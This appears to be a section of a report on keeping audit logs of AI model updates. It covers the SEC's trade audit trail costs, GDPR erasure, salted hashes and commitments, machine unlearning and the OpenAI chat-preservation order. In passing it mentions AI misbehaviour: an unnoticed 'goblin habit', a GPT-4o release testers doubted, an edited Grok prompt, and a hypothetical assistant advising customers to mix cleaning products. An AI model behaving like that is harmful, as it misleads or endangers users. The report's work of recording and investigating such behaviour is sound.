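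In 2016 the SEC expected the log to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, mainly because trading had grown. The plan allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, and it now holds more than 28 times the planned 29 petabytes. Much of this data is of little use. Price quotes from options market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) account for about 44 percent of all transaction volume, and the operators may now delete them after six months.

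An update log for one shared model would have only 1,752 entries a year, so its cost is unlikely to grow as the trading log's did. The trading log is more like an operation log that records every request a popular chatbot receives. A regulator that required AI companies to keep an operation log should expect the cost to grow with use, whatever the first estimate.

Savings brought the 2025 budget down to $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The SEC's March order also cut how long most data must be kept from six years to three. Only 2 percent of requests made with one search tool in 2025 concerned older trades. But the time limit for securities fraud cases is generally five years, and the SEC accepts that investigators will sometimes have to ask brokers for data the log no longer holds.

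CAT LLC estimates that deleting the older data saves $8.8 to $12 million a year, while moving it to cold storage would have saved $7.2 to $9.8 million. Regulators could therefore have kept the data for about $2 million a year, just over 1 percent of the budget, which seems a small price for evidence that a court might still need.

Who pays for the log has been disputed in court. *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the current arrangement, which splits the log's cost for each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version, ruling that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers and had left the log's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The SEC's replacement order, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (16 March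 2026), forbids billing brokers after 31 March 2028.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over running the log, with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports the argument that the old structure gave nobody a strong enough reason to control costs. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the proposal would take control away from 29 exchanges and associations, and comments are due by 25 January 2027. It would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. AI companies don't need that precision, but their clocks must agree for a log to show whether a conversation came before or after a prompt edit.

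The log's privacy risks have been as contentious as its cost. It was originally meant to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers, so that regulators could quickly identify who was behind a trade. The American Securities Association, which led the opposition, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In 2020 the SEC dropped the social security numbers and full dates of birth, and in February 2025 it exempted most Americans' names, addresses and birth years. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on 13 January, extended the exemption to all customers and required the operators to delete the copies they already held. The estimated savings were $7 to $9 million a year.

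Regulators can still follow one person's trades across brokers, because each customer has a code. A broker converts the customer's social security number into an interim value, and a separate part of the system converts that into the final code, which the broker never sees. An investigator who needs a name has to ask the broker for it. Some critics want the codes removed too. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reports that a leak of SEC case files strengthened their case in July. An AI company could similarly put a code for each user in the update log and keep the list of names in a separate system.

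## What do the records mean for the privacy of users and staff?

Using codes instead of names keeps customers' identities out of the update log. But investigators use the log to find out what a model learned from, which is often something a person wrote. The more exactly a record identifies that text, the more it can reveal about the person who wrote it.

Suppose a customer tells the furniture shop's assistant that they have just left their husband, have bad knees and need a sofa for a fourth-floor flat with no lift. The assistant saves "Fourth floor, no lift", which is not very sensitive. But the note's parent link leads to the whole conversation, so the shop has to keep the details about the separation and the bad knees to show where the note came from. If the customer also pressed the thumbs-up button, the same conversation goes into that day's training batch. At 18,240 rated conversations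 a day, the shop would collect about 6.7 million a year, and it might want to keep them for as long as anyone could complain about a model trained on them.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The UK kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU. A company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and must delete the data once that purpose is over. People can also ask a company to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond.

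The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce these rules. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for erasure. Two of them are that the company no longer needs the data, and that the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis. Of the five exceptions, the two that matter most for an update log allow a company to keep data if a law obliges it to or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

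The exception for legal duties is narrow. A shop that voluntarily keeps a complete update log can't cite a legal duty to keep it. The AI Act will require a general description of training data for high-risk systems, but that requirement would hardly justify keeping every conversation.

Legal claims are a better reason, since someone may sue over a defective product up to ten years after it went on the market. If the assistant told a customer to mix two cleaning products, the shop has good grounds to keep that conversation. It would find it hard to justify keeping the other 18,239 conversations in the batch for the same reason. The EDPB's report criticises organisations that apply the exceptions automatically instead of assessing each request. In a Maltese case it describes, the regulator ordered a car insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quote, because no law required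 the insurer to keep it.

### Why a hash may still be personal data

Erasure is awkward in a log built to expose deletions. If the shop removes a customer's words from entry 0413, it breaks the hash chain, and an auditor can't tell an honest deletion from a forgery.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) address a harder version of the problem. A blockchain is a hash-chained log copied across many organisations, so erasing something means changing every copy. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one company runs for itself, but the EDPB expects that company to justify using a chain for personal data, and suggests that the same safeguards could help.

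Under the guidelines, a company can't excuse itself by showing that erasure is technically impossible, because it chose the technology. If it didn't design for erasure at the start, it may have to delete the whole chain.

Removing the text and leaving only its hash does not protect privacy if someone can guess the text. Suppose it was "Customer 20417 has a nut allergy". Someone with a copy of the log who knows how the assistant words its entries can hash the same sentence for every customer number and every common medical condition. With 100,000 customers and 1,000 conditions, that makes 100 million sentences. A good graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it would find the match almost at once.

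The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned about such guessing in *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority and EDPS release guidance on hashing for data pseudonymization* gives the AEPD's example of an attacker who knows that a set of hashes comes from one operator's Spanish phone numbers. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, so there are at most 200 million to try, and knowing the operator shortens the list.

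The usual defence, which ReplayAudit also uses, is to add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

$$h = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

*m* is the text and *r* is the salt. If *r* has 256 random bits, anyone trying to guess the sentence would also have to guess the salt, which no computer could do. The shop keeps *m* and *r* outside the log and deletes both when the customer asks. Each entry needs a different salt, because deleting a shared salt would make every other entry impossible to check.

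In a summary of its earlier draft, the EDPB (2025) wrote that once the data outside the chain is gone, the proof alone can't identify anyone. The final guidelines are more careful and treat the hash as personal data while the company holds the text and the salt. After deletion, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person unless someone has broken the hash function or copied the salt. The guidelines also advise against putting hashed personal data on a chain, because it is often difficult to erase. A regulator might therefore not accept a salted hash in every case.

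The EDPB is more confident about cryptographic commitments that are "perfectly hiding". A well-known one is

$$C = g^m h^r$$

where *g* and *h* are now two fixed public numbers, *m* is the text written as a number, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. For every possible text there is some *r* that gives the same *C*. Once the shop has deleted *m* and *r*, even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the text, because all texts fit equally well.

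### Six ways to keep less

A company can reduce what its log reveals in several ways, but most of them leave an auditor with less information. In the table, either a customer has asked the shop to erase a conversation used in a training batch, or the shop has limited its records in advance.

| Method | What an auditor can still establish | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Data outside the log, then deleted | The update's time and approver; that a file with this hash existed | The text, and an exact repeat of the training |
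| Encryption key destroyed | The same, and that the encrypted file is unchanged | The text, and an exact repeat of the training |
| Deletion marker | When the item went, why, and who authorised its removal | Proof that the item was what the company describes |
| Pseudonyms | Which updates one account contributed to, and how much | The person's name, without the separate list |
| Time-limited detail | The number and dates of the conversations | Any test of whether particular conversations caused a behaviour |
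| Restricted access | Everything, under supervision | Nothing, but other outsiders must trust the few who can look |

The company should start by keeping personal data outside the log, so that it can delete a conversation without changing the chain. It should hash each conversation separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that the auditor can still verify the other 18,239 conversations after one is deleted. If the whole batch shared a single hash, one deletion would leave the auditor unable to check any of it.

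Deleting the main copy of a record may leave others in backups or on a developer's laptop. Half of the authorities that took part in the EDPB's investigation raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded backups by default when handling erasure requests, without giving a reason.

The shop encrypts each customer's conversations with a separate key and deletes that key on request, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including those in old backups. Ten million 32-byte keys take up only 320 megabytes. But the keys need their own backups, and if one copy of a key is forgotten, the conversations can still be read. The EDPB adds that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and that any encryption will eventually become obsolete if the company keeps the log indefinitely, so deleting keys is safer when the log has an end date.

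A deletion marker is a note left in place of a deleted item. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI systems that use personal data, recommends recording what the company deleted, when, and who authorised it. The note has to be vague enough not to reveal the deleted information. For example, "Deleted: nut allergy, customer 20417" would still disclose the allergy that the customer wanted removed from the record.

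A company could also abuse the markers. If it expected a lawsuit, it could delete an embarrassing conversation and record the reason as "privacy request". Each marker should therefore give the number of the customer's request, as listed in a separate register, so that an auditor can check that the customer made it. If a customer only wants to correct a mistake, such as a wrong hallway width, the EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling the earlier one may sometimes be enough.

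Pseudonyms let an auditor see that one account supplied 4,000 of a day's ratings without learning whose it was. The weakness is in the conversations themselves. Suppose that one in 20 of the shop's 100,000 customers lives on a fourth floor without a lift, one in 30 has an 80-centimetre hallway and one in 200 wants the Larch sofa. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of customers who fit all three is

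$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{30} \times \frac{1}{200} \approx 0.8$$

Anyone who has visited that customer's flat could recognise the conversation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, make the same point with the example of a street where several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both.

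Under the draft, whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. If a firm audits the shop's coded log on the shop's behalf, the data is personal for the firm too, because the shop can identify the customers. The same log might be anonymous for an independent researcher who has no realistic way to identify them. Giving each customer a new code every month would make them harder to recognise, but an auditor could then no longer spot an account that had been sending malicious ratings since the spring. Replacing a name with a code also doesn't satisfy a request for erasure. The EDPB's report found organisations using basic pseudonyms or partial masking instead of deletion, and concluded that this was not enough.

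If the shop limits how long it keeps detail, it might keep conversations for six months and after that only the batch's size, dates and reward rule. Six months would have been long enough for the goblin habit in OpenAI's models, but not for a habit that nobody noticed until the following year. Different records need different limits, but one organisation in the EDPB's investigation had taken the longest retention period for any of its data and applied it to everything. If the shop suspends deletion during an investigation, it should do so only for the batches that could have affected the suspect version.

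Restricting access keeps the evidence complete, so investigators will like this method best. It protects customers from curious staff, but it doesn't shorten the time during which a thief or a court could obtain their conversations.

### Finding what to delete

Privacy is also a reason to keep records of where data went, because a company can't delete data that it can't find. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities questioned organisations about erasure, and 764 replied. According to the EDPB, some had trouble finding all the data covered by a request because they had no record of where they stored it, and one believed that emails weren't covered.

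An assistant with a memory makes the search harder because it writes new entries from old ones. Ding and colleagues warn that information from a deleted record can survive in something the system derived from it. If the shop deletes the conversation about the fourth-floor flat, the summary may still include "Two people must carry it up." The shop has to follow the parent links before it deletes anything, because the deletion may remove the links too.

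The shop also has to keep some record of its deletions. If its computers fail and staff restore last month's backup, the conversations erased since then come back. The EDPB therefore wants organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to restored systems. A list of customer codes and dates is enough for this, but it is still a record of the customers whose data the shop agreed to erase.

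### Training in shards

Removing a person's influence from weights that a company trained in the ordinary way is a separate and harder task. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe a way of training that makes it easier, as long as the company knows where each example went. They call it SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards.
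2. It trains a separate model on each shard, so no example affects more than one model.
3. It divides each shard into slices, adds them one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. When a request comes in, all the models answer it, and the software combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

Suppose the shop trains a model to sort complaints, using 100,000 conversations split into 20 shards of ten slices each. A customer asks for erasure, and the record shows that their only conversation is in slice 6 of shard 7. The shop goes back to the checkpoint before slice 6, removes the conversation, and retrains shard 7's model from there. It doesn't need to retrain the other 19 models because it didn't train them on that conversation.

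If the shop trains on each slice once, in order, the average share of the training that it has to repeat for one request is

$$\frac{R+1}{2RS}$$

where *S* is the number of shards and *R* is the number of slices in each. With 20 shards and ten slices, this is 2.75 percent. Bourtoule and colleagues train on all the earlier slices again at each stage, so their savings follow a different formula. In their tests, SISA removed examples 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers.

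The advantage shrinks when many people ask at once. If the shop waits until it has 30 requests, each for one conversation in a random shard, it can expect to retrain

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{30} \approx 79\%$$

of its models at least in part. Putting all of one customer's conversations in the same shard helps, but the shop then has to know whose they are when it trains.

SISA needs a record linking each customer to a shard and a slice. Without it, the shop would have to retrain all 20 models to be sure the customer's data was gone. The method suits a complaint sorter better than a chatbot, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data and running 20 large language models for every answer would be very expensive. Even with SISA, the shop has to delete the old checkpoints that learned from the erased conversation, but an investigator may need those checkpoints to test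 how the assistant behaved in March.

### OpenAI's deleted chats

Once a company stores conversations, other people may want them for their own purposes. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023 over the use of its journalism to train AI models. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

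OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order required it to keep even those chats for users of the free service and most paid plans. Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It called the demand an overreach, though as the defendant it had other reasons to object.

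The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after OpenAI and the news organisations reached an agreement. The judge confirmed this in an order on 9 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI wrote later in October that it still held a limited set of user data from April to September, and MLex reports that this excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on.

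In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details gave users some protection but also made the disclosure easier to justify.

These were ordinary chat logs, and the people who had deleted their chats had no part in the lawsuit. An archive that links conversations to customers and to later versions of a model would interest even more people. The police or the lawyer for the husband in the sofa example might ask for it. An update log therefore needs a written limit on what it can be used for, but a court can override that limit, so the surest protection is to delete conversations before anyone asks for them.

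### The people who approve updates

An update log also contains information about staff. The furniture shop's log records the minute L. Chen signed the prompt edit. After a year of such entries, a manager could work out when Chen starts work, how long Chen spends on each decision, and how often Chen says no.

The EDPB's draft on anonymisation explains that, under data protection law, information about a thing can also be about a person, depending on how someone uses it and what effect it has. A car's service record becomes information about the mechanic if an employer uses it to judge productivity. A taxi's location may help a company plan routes, but it also shows when the driver takes a break. The draft doesn't discuss people who approve AI updates, but by the same reasoning, the record of an update can also be information about the person who approved it.

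Some safeguards against careless approval, such as timing each decision or slipping in a faulty update as a test, make the monitoring of approvers more intrusive. If the company uses the results to rank its staff, approvers have a reason to leave updates open while they do something else. The company should tell approvers what it records and keep those records out of individual performance reviews. In Germany, the works council, which represents staff, generally has a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor employees.

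Publishing the records carries a different risk, because staff named in them could be threatened. If xAI had named whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025, that person could have faced threats from strangers before anyone had established what happened. The public version of a log can give only a role, such as "head of customer service", with the name kept in a restricted register for regulators and courts. The company then needs a dated list of who held each role. Giving only the role offers little protection in a small firm, since anyone can look up who runs customer service.

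Digital signatures complicate deletion. The EDPB's blockchain guidelines apply retention limits to public keys that identify a person, and to the entries signed with the matching private keys. If Chen leaves and the shop deletes the link between Chen's name and public key, an auditor can still check that the holder of that key signed entry 0413, but can't find out who it was. The shop could reasonably keep the link for as long as someone might bring a claim over that update. It has a stronger case for refusing Chen's request for early erasure than a customer's, because it needs to keep only a name and a key, and identifying the approver is one of the main reasons for having the log.

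Testers probably need more protection than approvers. The OpenAI staff who thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off had no power to stop the release, and a tester in that position may hesitate to write down a doubt if a manager can search the log by tester name. The log could show the approver the warning under a code and keep the tester's name in the restricted register, so that an investigator could still ask what the tester had noticed.
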